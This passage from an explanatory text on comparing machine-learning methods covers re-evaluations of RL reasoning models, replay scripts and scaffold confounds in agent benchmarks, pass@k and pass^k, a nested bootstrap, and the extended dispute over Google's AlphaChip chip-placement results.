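Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, applied this rule to published models. They ran each one and its base model on the same software and hardware, but used the prompt format each model was trained on and tuned the sampling settings for each. The table shows average accuracy over ten evaluations on two years of AIME, an American maths competition with 30 problems a year. Each evaluation, which the paper calls a seed, is another set of rollouts from the same finished model.

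| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill 1.5B (base)** | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math 7B (base)** | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 percent on several benchmarks. In the new evaluation, their three models beat the base model by only 0.2 to 2.6 points on AIME 2024. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points, and a single evaluation can easily show a gain by chance. The same model's score also differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters.

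Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that DeepScaleR was the only model trained from R1-Distill 1.5B by reinforcement learning that improved robustly. This is slightly too harsh for AIME 2024, because part of their argument compares averages over several evaluations with the spread of single evaluations. By their own figures, STILL-3's six-point lead is about 2.6 standard errors and FastCuRL's lead is about 3.7 standard errors, so both models are probably better on those 30 problems. The 2025 problems are the more important test. On these, STILL-3's lead shrinks to 1.7 points, and LIMR's ten-point lead over its own base model disappears.

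They also found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, produced larger and more lasting gains. OpenThinker, for example, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 12.3 to 30.5 on AIME 2024 and from 7.3 to 26.0 on AIME 2025. However, the worked solutions came from larger models, a source of knowledge that reinforcement learning from correct answers lacks. The result can help someone choose a training recipe, but it does not isolate the effect of the training algorithm.

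### A script that never looks at the screen

The tasks themselves can undermine a comparison of agents. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recorded a frontier model's successful action sequences on computer and phone tasks. They then wrote a script of about one megabyte that repeats the clicks and keystrokes in the same order without access to the screen. They tested it on two established benchmarks, OSWorld and MobileWorld, and on their own, DigiWorld.

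| Success rate | OSWorld | MobileWorld | DigiWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 70.6% | 32.7% | 45.7% |
| Replay script | 71.1% | 41.5% | 6.9% |

The source model was Claude Opus 4.6 on OSWorld and DigiWorld, and Gemini 3 Pro on MobileWorld. D'Oro and colleagues could run only 96 of MobileWorld's 201 tasks reliably. OSWorld and MobileWorld reset each task to the same starting state, so a sequence of actions that worked once nearly always works again. DigiWorld changes the task's details, the app's data, its visual theme and its opening screen, so the script succeeds only on simple tasks such as logging out, where the right button is always in the same place.

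The Brute exposed this same weakness in Atari games. The script's success proves that an agent can score well on these benchmarks without using the screen, but not that Claude or Gemini did so. D'Oro and colleagues make the stronger claim that static benchmarks largely measure whether an agent knows the right sequence. Their experiment doesn't show how much of any model's score comes from memory. Neither does the source model's lower score on DigiWorld, because the tasks are different.

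The script's expected score equals a common metric called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Suppose a model succeeds at sending an email 90 percent of the time and at booking a flight 20 percent of the time. Its average success rate is 55 percent. Someone records three attempts at each task and keeps a successful one if there is one. The chance of having a recording to replay is

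$$1 - 0.1^3 = 0.999 \quad\text{for the email,}\qquad 1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488 \quad\text{for the flight}$$

If each task always starts in the same state and responds in the same way, the script succeeds on exactly the tasks for which it has a recording. Its expected score is therefore the average of these two numbers, 74 percent, which is also the model's pass@3. With ten attempts per task, the script's expected score and the model's pass@10 are both 95 percent. If the model has some chance of success on every task, the script's expected score approaches 100 percent as the number of attempts grows.

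### When pass@k is legitimate

Researchers introduced pass@k to evaluate programs that write code. A programmer can generate ten candidate functions, test each one and keep one that passes. The other nine do no harm, and the tests are available when the programmer needs the function. The same applies to mathematical proofs that a computer can check. In these cases, pass@k measures what a user can obtain, provided that the comparison gives each method the same $k$ and counts the compute used for all the attempts.

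An agent that operates a bank account changes the account with every attempt. If its first two attempts pay the wrong people, a correct third payment does not make the result a success. The user also has no benchmark program to report which attempt worked. D'Oro and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the success rate of a single attempt for such agents. The agent may notice and correct a mistake within that attempt, since this is part of its policy. But if the agent may restart from a clean state after the benchmark reports a failure, the metric is pass@k, even if the paper uses a different term.

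### A bootstrap for nested tasks

Varying the tasks prevents simple replay but makes uncertainty harder to calculate. DigiWorld has 15 apps with 387 scenarios, such as sending money to a contact. Each scenario can appear with many combinations of data, theme and opening screen, and the agent can attempt each configuration several times. An automatic check removes configurations that are impossible or already solved, leaving more than 3.2 million.

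Results within a scenario tend to be similar. In an extreme case, an agent always succeeds on half of the scenarios and always fails on the rest. Resampling only its attempts at each scenario would give the same score every time and a confidence interval of zero width, although another set of scenarios could easily produce a different score. D'Oro and colleagues therefore extend the ordinary bootstrap to every level at which results can vary:

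1. Within each app, draw as many scenarios as it has, with repeats allowed.
2. Within each drawn scenario, resample the task details, data, themes and opening screens independently.
3. Within each resulting configuration, resample the attempts.
4. Calculate the success rate for each app, and average the 15 rates.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times and report the middle 95 percent of the averages.

The interval applies only to these 15 apps because the apps are never resampled. Averaging by app keeps an app with 58 scenarios from counting about four times as much as one with 14.

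To test the procedure, they simulated 200 experiments with a known true score, using levels of variation estimated from real results. When they resampled only attempts, the 95 percent interval contained the true score in 17 percent of the experiments. Resampling configurations as well raised this to 56 percent, and the full procedure reached 95 percent. In another simulation, where scenarios within an app differed less in difficulty, the full procedure's intervals contained the true score every time but were five times as wide as those from resampling attempts alone. The full procedure can therefore be too cautious when an app's scenarios are similar in difficulty.

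These intervals overlapped for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro on DigiWorld, and GPT-5.4 was clearly behind. D'Oro and colleagues conclude from the overlap that the difference between the first two is not statistically meaningful. The test would be more sensitive if it drew the same scenarios for both models in each repetition and calculated an interval for the difference in their scores, because variation in scenario difficulty would then largely cancel out.

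They also changed one feature at a time and found that a new theme alone moved Claude's success rate by 16 points on average. Much of this is probably chance, since they estimate that the true standard deviation between configurations of a scenario is only about 5 points.

### Separating the model from its scaffold

The program around the model, often called a scaffold or harness, may retry failed requests, remove duplicates or decide when to stop, and the agent's score then includes this work. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found an extreme case in ComtradeBench, a benchmark where an agent must collect trade records from an unreliable online service (*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, 2026). With the standard scaffold, Kimi and Claude models both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

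The scaffold made nearly all the important decisions. The scoring program checked the format of the submission and the agent's description of its work but never compared the records with the correct ones, so invented records scored the same as real ones.

Zhang and colleagues then changed the scaffold and the scorer separately, on one task with five episodes per model. In the "minimal" scaffold, the model has to handle retries, duplicates and submission itself. The new scorer gives 1 for exactly the right records and 0 if none is right. The table shows four of the seven models.

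| Scaffold | Scorer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Old | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Standard | New | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Minimal | Old | 0.948 | 0.768 | 0.614 | 0.523 |
| Minimal | New | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.400 | 0.000 |

All seven models submitted identical files with the standard scaffold, so a better scorer could not distinguish them. With the minimal scaffold, the old scorer gave the models different scores, but it gave Llama more than half marks for submissions with no correct records and ranked GPT-5 well below Claude when both models' submissions were perfect.

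The minimal scaffold also affects the model's score. Llama collected about 83 percent of the records when the scaffold handled the paging and wrote the final file, but it submitted nothing usable when it had to copy out the records itself. Its score of zero therefore reflects its failure to copy the records at least as much as its decisions about faults.

The effect of the scaffold is less certain on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose scorer does check outcomes. Zhang and colleagues ran three models with each of the benchmark's four built-in scaffolds. Changing only the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 0.267 and changed the models' ranking. But each combination attempted 15 tasks once each, so the largest shift amounts to four tasks, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

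### Equal prompts, tools, retries and money

To support a claim about models, a paper must test each model with the same scaffold, and preferably with several, in case one suits a particular model. If the claim is about complete agents, each team can use its own scaffold, but the result then applies to the model and scaffold together. In both cases, the paper should state which decisions the scaffold makes.

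Giving every model the same prompt is not always fair. A prompt that a team has refined for months on its own model gives that model an advantage. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models lose accuracy without the conversation format from their training, while some base models may do better without it. The best sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, also differs between models. Prompts and temperatures are therefore best treated as hyperparameters and tuned with the same budget for each model, on tasks that are not used for the evaluation.

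The tools and step limits should match too, unless they are part of the claim. An agent that can query a calendar's database has an easier task than one that must read the calendar from a screenshot. A limit of 15 steps may cut off an agent that works in small steps and would have finished in 20.

Comparing agents by cost in money accounts for long answers, repeated attempts and expensive models. Suppose agent A costs 20 cents per attempt and succeeds on 60 percent of tasks, while agent B costs a dollar and succeeds on 75 percent. Three attempts by A cost at most 60 cents. If every attempt has an independent 60 percent chance of success, A solves 94 percent of tasks within three attempts, more than B and for less money. If A always fails on the same 40 percent of tasks, retries add nothing and B solves more. Retries also help only if the user can recognise a success and undo a failure.

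Comparing success at several spending limits shows which case applies. The cost should include failed attempts and any calls to other models, such as one that checks the answers. Prices change within months, so researchers should also report the number of tokens, the exact model version and the date.

### Consistency across repeated tries

A user who relies on an agent every day needs it to succeed every time, which pass@k does not measure. The opposite metric, pass^k, is the chance that all of $k$ tries succeed. If $c$ of $n$ recorded tries were correct, the estimates are

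$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With five correct answers out of six, pass@4 is 100 percent and pass^4 is 33 percent. Two agents with the same average success rate can also differ greatly on these metrics. An agent that always solves the same 75 percent of tasks scores 75 percent on both, while an agent with a 75 percent chance of solving each task scores 99.6 percent on pass@4 and 32 percent on pass^4.

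*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. The strictest score requires 16 correct answers per family, four to each variant.

| | One try | Four tries at one question | Four tries at all four variants |
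|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

These five models average about 97 percent on a single try and 86 percent on the strictest score. Repeating the same question accounts for little of this drop. Most of it comes from adding the variants, and much of that is because more variants give a model more chances to fail. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on the four variants were independent, its score would be $0.938^4$, or 77 percent, which is close to the observed 80.5. The strict score mostly magnifies small differences in the error rate. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points on the strict score.

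The failure rates apply to unusually tricky questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model in their test panel had got wrong. Individual people also made mistakes, answering the first question in each family correctly 90.8 percent of the time, but nobody measured how consistently one person would answer all 16 times. The score also depends on how long a model reasons before it answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5's strict score rose from 35.3 percent at its low effort setting to 67.6 percent at its high setting, so a comparison of reliability has to report the effort setting and its cost.

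For agents, Zhang and colleagues report the worst score alongside the average. Over 50 episodes with the minimal scaffold, GPT-5 averaged 0.930 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.924, but GPT-5's worst episode scored 0 and Claude Haiku's scored 0.787. The worst score can only fall or stay the same as episodes are added, so comparing it is fair only when every agent runs the same number of episodes. Claude Haiku also scored higher on the average of the worst fifth of episodes, 0.799 to 0.720, a measure less sensitive to a single failure.

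## Reporting a comparison and checking one: the dispute over chip placement

Outsiders can detect most of the errors described so far, but only if the researchers publish enough material. The table lists what a report should contain and what each item lets a reader detect.

| The report contains | A reader can detect |
|---|---|
| Code for every method, including the baselines, with version numbers | Undocumented steps, a weakened baseline |
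| The tasks and training data, or a public equivalent | Test tasks that resemble the training tasks, results that hold only on private tasks |
| All settings tried, with their ranges | Unequal tuning, a score from the luckiest setting |
| The score for each seed | Too few runs, a few very good or very bad runs behind an average |
| Data, computation, hardware and running time, including any pre-training | A win due to extra computation, a method stopped too early |
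| Scores for each task on every measure | Failures hidden in an average, a metric that suits one method |
| Exclusions, with reasons | Missing tasks, failed runs left out |
| A dated plan for the analysis | Tasks, metrics or tests chosen after the results |

A long dispute over chip placement shows what happens when several of these items are missing. In June 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google published *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design* in *Nature*. They reported that a learned policy could lay out the large components of a chip in under six hours and match or beat human experts on all key measures. Google now calls the method AlphaChip.

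### The task and its two sets of measures

A chip block contains macros, which are large rectangular components such as memory arrays, and many more standard cells, which are small logic gates. Macro placement means positioning the macros so that they don't overlap and so that they leave suitable room for the cells and wires. Commercial software then places the cells and routes the wires.

AlphaChip's policy places one macro at a time on a grid. When every macro has a position, the program arranges clusters of standard cells by letting connected components attract each other and overlapping ones repel each other. It then calculates a proxy cost, and the policy's reward is the negative of this cost:

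$$\text{cost} = W + \gamma D + \lambda C$$

$W$ estimates wire length. For each set of pins to be connected, the program takes the smallest rectangle around them and adds its width and height. It averages these sums over all connections and divides by the width plus the height of the block. $D$ is the average density of the fullest tenth of the grid cells. $C$ is the average of the highest 5 percent of congestion values across the grid, where congestion is the demand for wiring space.

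Engineers judge the finished layout by other measures, which are available only after routing: actual wire length, power, standard-cell area and timing. Signals have to arrive before a deadline set by the chip's clock. Worst negative slack is the amount by which the latest signal misses this deadline, and total negative slack, called "total lateness" below, is the sum of these amounts for all late signals. The proxy cost contains no timing term, so a policy can improve timing only indirectly.

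The main results in Nature covered five blocks of Google's TPU, a chip for AI computation. The policy had first trained on 20 other blocks. The baselines were human designers, simulated annealing, and RePlAce, an academic program that spreads components apart as if they were electric charges.

### Missing data, code and settings

Google released code in January 2022, seven months after the paper, but did not release the TPU blocks. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego rebuilt the method from this release. They had to reverse-engineer the proxy cost and the placement of clusters because the code for both was available only in compiled form.

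Different sources gave different weights for the proxy cost. The Nature paper gives 0.01 for both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, the released code used 1.0 and 0.5, and Google engineers recommended 0.5 for both. Cheng and colleagues also found that the code forms its clusters using positions that a commercial design tool has already assigned to the components, a step the paper does not mention. On one design, the final wires were 7 to 10 percent shorter with these positions than with meaningless ones.

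Igor Markov, a specialist in chip layout, published a broader critique, *The False Dawn* (2023). He points out that the Nature paper did not give the number or sizes of the macros in each TPU block, and that its six hours excluded the training on 20 other blocks. The paper compared the policy with annealing but did not report the final chip measures for annealing. It also ran RePlAce on clusters of cells, although RePlAce works best when it can move every cell separately. Google later explained that its designers had used commercial placement software, so the human baseline was partly automated.

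Markov's follow-up article, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), adds that five blocks is a small sample for measures as noisy as timing. Given these points, a reader of the Nature paper could not rule out a weak baseline, an incomplete budget or a lucky result, though the points do not prove that the results were wrong.

### The annealing baseline

Simulated annealing starts from some layout and repeatedly tries a small change, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that lowers the cost. It also keeps a change that raises the cost by $\Delta$ with probability

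$$e^{-\Delta/T}$$

where the temperature $T$ falls during the run. At $T = 0.005$, the program accepts 37 percent of the changes that raise the cost by 0.005. These early sacrifices let it escape layouts that no single change can improve.

The version of annealing in the Nature paper could swap, shift and mirror macros. In an unpublished 2022 manuscript, a second group at Google added longer moves and shuffles of several macros, and reported that annealing then beat the learned policy. Cheng and colleagues built their baseline from that description. They ran 320 copies in parallel for 12.5 hours and kept the layout with the lowest proxy cost.

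The comparison covered three open processor designs, Ariane (133 macros), BlackParrot (220) and MemPool Group (324), each in 45-nanometre and 12-nanometre manufacturing technologies. Annealing reached a lower proxy cost than the learned policy in four of the six cases and shorter final wires in five, while the policy had less total lateness in four. On 17 older public circuits, annealing had a lower proxy cost than the policy every time, and RePlAce's was lower still. Human experts beat the policy on the final measures for the two larger designs.

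A commercial placer from Cadence produced shorter wires than the policy in all six cases. According to running times collected by Markov, it took 3 to 76 minutes on the 45-nanometre designs, while the policy took 32 to 81 hours. But the policy had less total lateness than the placer in three of the six cases, including both versions of Ariane.

Markov concludes that annealing gives better and less noisy results. This is true of the proxy cost, whose standard deviation on Ariane was 0.002 between annealing runs and 0.046 between training runs. But annealing's timing results on the same design were noisier, with total lateness varying by 62.5 nanoseconds, against 36.9 for the policy. The policy's average lateness was also lower, at 65 nanoseconds against 116, although with six annealing runs this difference could be due to chance.

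### Google's defence

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, reply that the San Diego study did not test their method. They make four main objections:

- **Pre-training.** The policy in Nature had trained for 48 hours on 20 blocks before it saw the test blocks. The policy in the 2023 study started from nothing on each design. In Google's own test on Ariane, an untrained policy took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six.
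- **Computation.** The 2023 study collected experience with 26 parallel processes and trained on eight GPUs. Google had used 512 processes and 16 GPUs.
- **Convergence.** Training curves were available for four of the six cases. In two of these, the loss was still falling when training stopped, and in the other two it had jumped upwards partway through.
- **Test chips.** Google's blocks use technologies below 7 nanometres, where wiring becomes congested at lower densities. The weights in the proxy cost may need adjusting for older technologies.

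The pre-training objection is strong. A method that learns from earlier chips should be tested with that learning included, and the computation this takes can be spread over later uses, as with the routing solvers. Goldie and colleagues also hold their critics to the standard of openness, saying that they asked more than ten times for the processed 45-nanometre designs behind the 2023 results and did not receive them.

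They dispute the importance of the initial positions, which the policy itself never receives. When they formed the clusters for one TPU block without these positions, the estimated wirelength improved slightly, from 5,176 to 5,133.

Google also has evidence from a blind internal study, which outsiders cannot rerun. In May 2020, the engineer responsible for each of 20 TPU blocks ranked anonymous layouts by their final measures, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial placer by 13 blocks to 4, with three ties, and another by 15 to 1, with four ties. If AlphaChip and the first placer were equally good, AlphaChip would win at least 13 of the 17 decided blocks only about 2 percent of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the settings of the commercial programs remain unknown. Goldie and colleagues explain that the licences for such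 programs prohibit public comparisons.

Google has put AlphaChip's layouts into production, with 10 in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the next generation. Markov suggests that a company may use its own tool on unimportant blocks even if the tool is slightly inferior. Goldie and colleagues answer that the TPU is worth far more to Google than a research paper, and that its designers took a long time to trust the layouts. Production use is good evidence that the layouts were acceptable, but it doesn't show how well annealing or a commercial placer would have done on the same blocks.

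Markov also alleges misconduct, which Goldie and colleagues deny. Nature added a warning to the paper in September 2023 and investigated. In September 2024 it removed the warning and published an addendum by Goldie and colleagues. An editor had told them that there was "little that actually needs correcting". The addendum came with a pre-trained version of the policy and, according to Markov's 2024 article, a result for one more private TPU block. By then, the author of the commentary that Nature had printed with the original paper had retracted the commentary.

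Several participants have a stake in the outcome. Goldie and colleagues are defending their own paper. They point out that Markov worked for a company that sells competing software and co-wrote the unpublished Google manuscript that his critique treats as an independent evaluation. Kahng is the senior author of RePlAce and reviewed the Nature paper. These interests make experiments that others can rerun more valuable, though they don't settle the technical questions.

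### The updated assessment

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues repeated their study in response to Google's objections. A journal accepted the resulting paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in December 2025. They tested AlphaChip trained from scratch and also starting from Google's released pre-trained version. They increased the number of parallel processes from 26 to 256, doubled the length of training, and repeated failed runs before recording a failure. They also added designs in 7-nanometre technology.

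They strengthened the annealing baseline too. Its 80 copies now stop nine times during a run, and the eight best layouts replace all the others. The new version uses a quarter of the processors and reaches a proxy cost up to 26 percent lower. These are the results for BlackParrot in the 45-nanometre technology:

| | Proxy cost | Final wires (m) | Power (mW) | Total lateness (ns) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
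| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 4,822 | 1,203 | 57 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | 1,487 | 64 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | 3,013 | 11 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4,485 | 868 | 0.3 |
| Commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | 356 | 0.3 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | 322 | under 12 |

Pre-training shortened the wires by almost a third here, so Google was right that leaving it out could matter. Even with pre-training, AlphaChip still did worse than the other methods on wirelength and power. Over nine cases (three designs in three technologies), annealing had a lower proxy cost than pre-trained AlphaChip in six and shorter wires in seven. Timing was less one-sided. Cheng and colleagues write that AlphaChip had less total lateness in six cases, although their table supports at most five.

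At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, the computation for the pre-trained run in the table would cost about \$2,100, and for the annealing run about \$36.

Cheng and colleagues list the remaining gap on each of Google's objections as "None", which is too generous in some places. For example, they still used half as many GPUs and parallel processes as the Nature paper. They defend this by citing Google's own later work, which recommends eight GPUs for the batch size they used and found that more processes speed up training without improving the result. A direct comparison is better evidence. On the one 7-nanometre design that Google has released, a version of Ariane, Google's published run had a proxy cost of 0.787. Cheng and colleagues reached 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 with pre-training, so their set-up did not handicap the policy on that design. Annealing reached a lower cost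 than either, at 0.750.

The evidence on pre-training is mixed. On Ariane, in three technologies, a policy trained from scratch needed about as long as a pre-trained one to reach a good layout, which contradicts Google's figures of 48 hours from scratch and six with pre-training. But pre-training did help on the largest test, a block with 532 macros made by joining four copies of Ariane. Training from scratch failed in three attempts, while the pre-trained policy reached a proxy cost of 0.707 after 189 hours. Annealing reached a lower cost, 0.693, in ten hours. According to the addendum, Google has used AlphaChip in production on blocks with more than 500 macros, so this size is relevant, though a real block would not consist of four identical parts.

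When Cheng and colleagues tried to pre-train a policy themselves, training failed on the more varied sets of layouts. They leave open whether more computation would have prevented this. Nobody outside Google can repeat the pre-training on 20 TPU blocks or check whether any of them resembled the test blocks.

The new results support Google on the initial positions. In a 7-nanometre version of Ariane, AlphaChip did no worse on the final measures when the clusters were formed without useful positions. Cheng and colleagues note that this differs from their earlier finding, which they obtained with an older version of the code, half as much training and a different technology.

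The objection to the test chips is only partly resolved. Google's released version of Ariane lacks the timing information needed for a full evaluation, so that design has only proxy costs and estimated wirelengths. The other 7-nanometre designs use an academic model of the technology, and final measures for a real TPU block are still missing.

Google had also objected to a comparison with commercial software newer than its paper. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran the 2019, 2020 and 2021 versions of the Cadence placer on the 7-nanometre Ariane. The 2019 version produced wires 13 percent shorter than those of pre-trained AlphaChip, but its total lateness was worse, at 129 nanoseconds compared with 105. The updated study uses a 2024 version of RePlAce, so RePlAce's good results do not show that the comparison in Nature was wrong at the time.

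Most of these comparisons rest on one run per method. The exception is the 7-nanometre Ariane, on which Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times and ran annealing with ten seeds:

| Average (standard deviation) | AlphaChip, from scratch | Annealing |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy cost | 0.949 (0.010) | 0.926 (0.010) |
| Final wires (m) | 1.008 (0.015) | 0.898 (0.005) |
| Power (mW) | 504.9 (1.3) | 503.7 (1.2) |
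| Total lateness (ns) | 160 (88) | 94 (33) |

By Welch's t-test, the differences in proxy cost and wirelength are far larger than chance would produce, while the differences in power and total lateness fall just short of significance at the 5 percent level. Cheng and colleagues did not repeat runs of the pre-trained version in this way, so its wins and losses against annealing on single designs are less certain, especially for timing. They also found that AlphaChip's results varied between runs with the same seed on the same machine, and sometimes one run succeeded and another failed.

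### How well the proxy cost predicts the finished chip

All these runs of AlphaChip and annealing minimise the proxy cost, but a lower proxy cost is useful only if it leads to a better chip. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues ranked 15 of the policy's layouts for Ariane by proxy cost and compared that ranking with those by final measures. Kendall's tau was 0.26 for wirelength, 0.20 for worst negative slack, and 0.05 for both power and total negative slack.

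Goldie and colleagues read these figures as a weak but positive correlation. They object that the study included only layouts with a proxy cost below 0.9, which excludes most of the results in the study's main table. A narrow range weakens correlations. But with only 15 layouts, unrelated rankings could easily produce a tau of 0.26 by chance, so the data could not establish either view.

The updated study used 30 layouts of the 7-nanometre Ariane with costs below 1.0. Tau rose to 0.40 for wirelength and 0.32 for power, which is enough to rule out chance. For total negative slack it was 0.09, so the layout with the lower proxy cost had the better timing in about 55 percent of pairs. When comparing two good layouts, the proxy cost is therefore somewhat informative about wirelength and power but hardly better than a coin toss for timing.

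Differences between methods can be more misleading. In the BlackParrot table above, annealing has the best proxy cost but the worst timing, and the reverse is true of the human expert. Over the six layouts, tau between proxy cost and total lateness is −0.73. This case is extreme. Tau is −0.07 for MemPool Group in the same technology and 0.07 for BlackParrot at 12 nanometres, so there the proxy cost barely predicts which method has the better timing.

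The weights are part of the problem. With $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ at 0.5, wirelength makes up only 7 percent of pre-trained AlphaChip's cost on BlackParrot, with density and congestion making up the rest. With the 0.01 printed in Nature, wirelength would make up 78 percent. Rescoring the same six layouts with those weights moves the commercial placer to first place and the human expert from last to fourth, ahead of both versions of AlphaChip. This is not a fair comparison, because AlphaChip would have produced other layouts if it had trained with those weights, but it shows why readers need the exact weights to interpret a proxy cost.

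Researchers are still looking for a better objective. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes that placement quality also depends on factors such as power delivery and electrical characteristics, and argues for learning the reward from layouts by human experts. Such a reward could include considerations that nobody has managed to write into a formula, but it would still need testing against the final measures.

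### What public evidence can settle

Anyone with the necessary software licences can now run the released version of AlphaChip on open designs. On these designs, well-implemented annealing usually reaches a lower proxy cost with a small fraction of the computation, and a commercial placer produces shorter wires within minutes or a few hours. Other researchers, including one of the journal's reviewers, have replicated the annealing results. The public evidence therefore does not show that AlphaChip is generally better than earlier methods. It also does not show that AlphaChip is worse on timing, since AlphaChip has less total lateness than annealing in about half of the cases.

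The original claim compared a policy trained on 20 TPU blocks with Google's designers on five other blocks. The policy could do well on those five and poorly on open designs, for example if Google's blocks are so similar to one another that pre-training helps much more on them. Testing this would require the original blocks and a list of the training blocks. An independent group could receive them under a confidentiality agreement, run every method several times, and publish only the final measures. Even then, a fair comparison with the human designers would need records of how long they worked, which software they used and what they were trying to optimise.

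Google could provide weaker but useful evidence without revealing any TPU design. Patrick Madden, a chip-layout researcher at Binghamton University, told Communications of the ACM that companies can keep their methods secret and still compare the resulting layouts on public circuits. When the magazine asked Google and DeepMind for AlphaChip's results on such benchmarks, they did not supply any.
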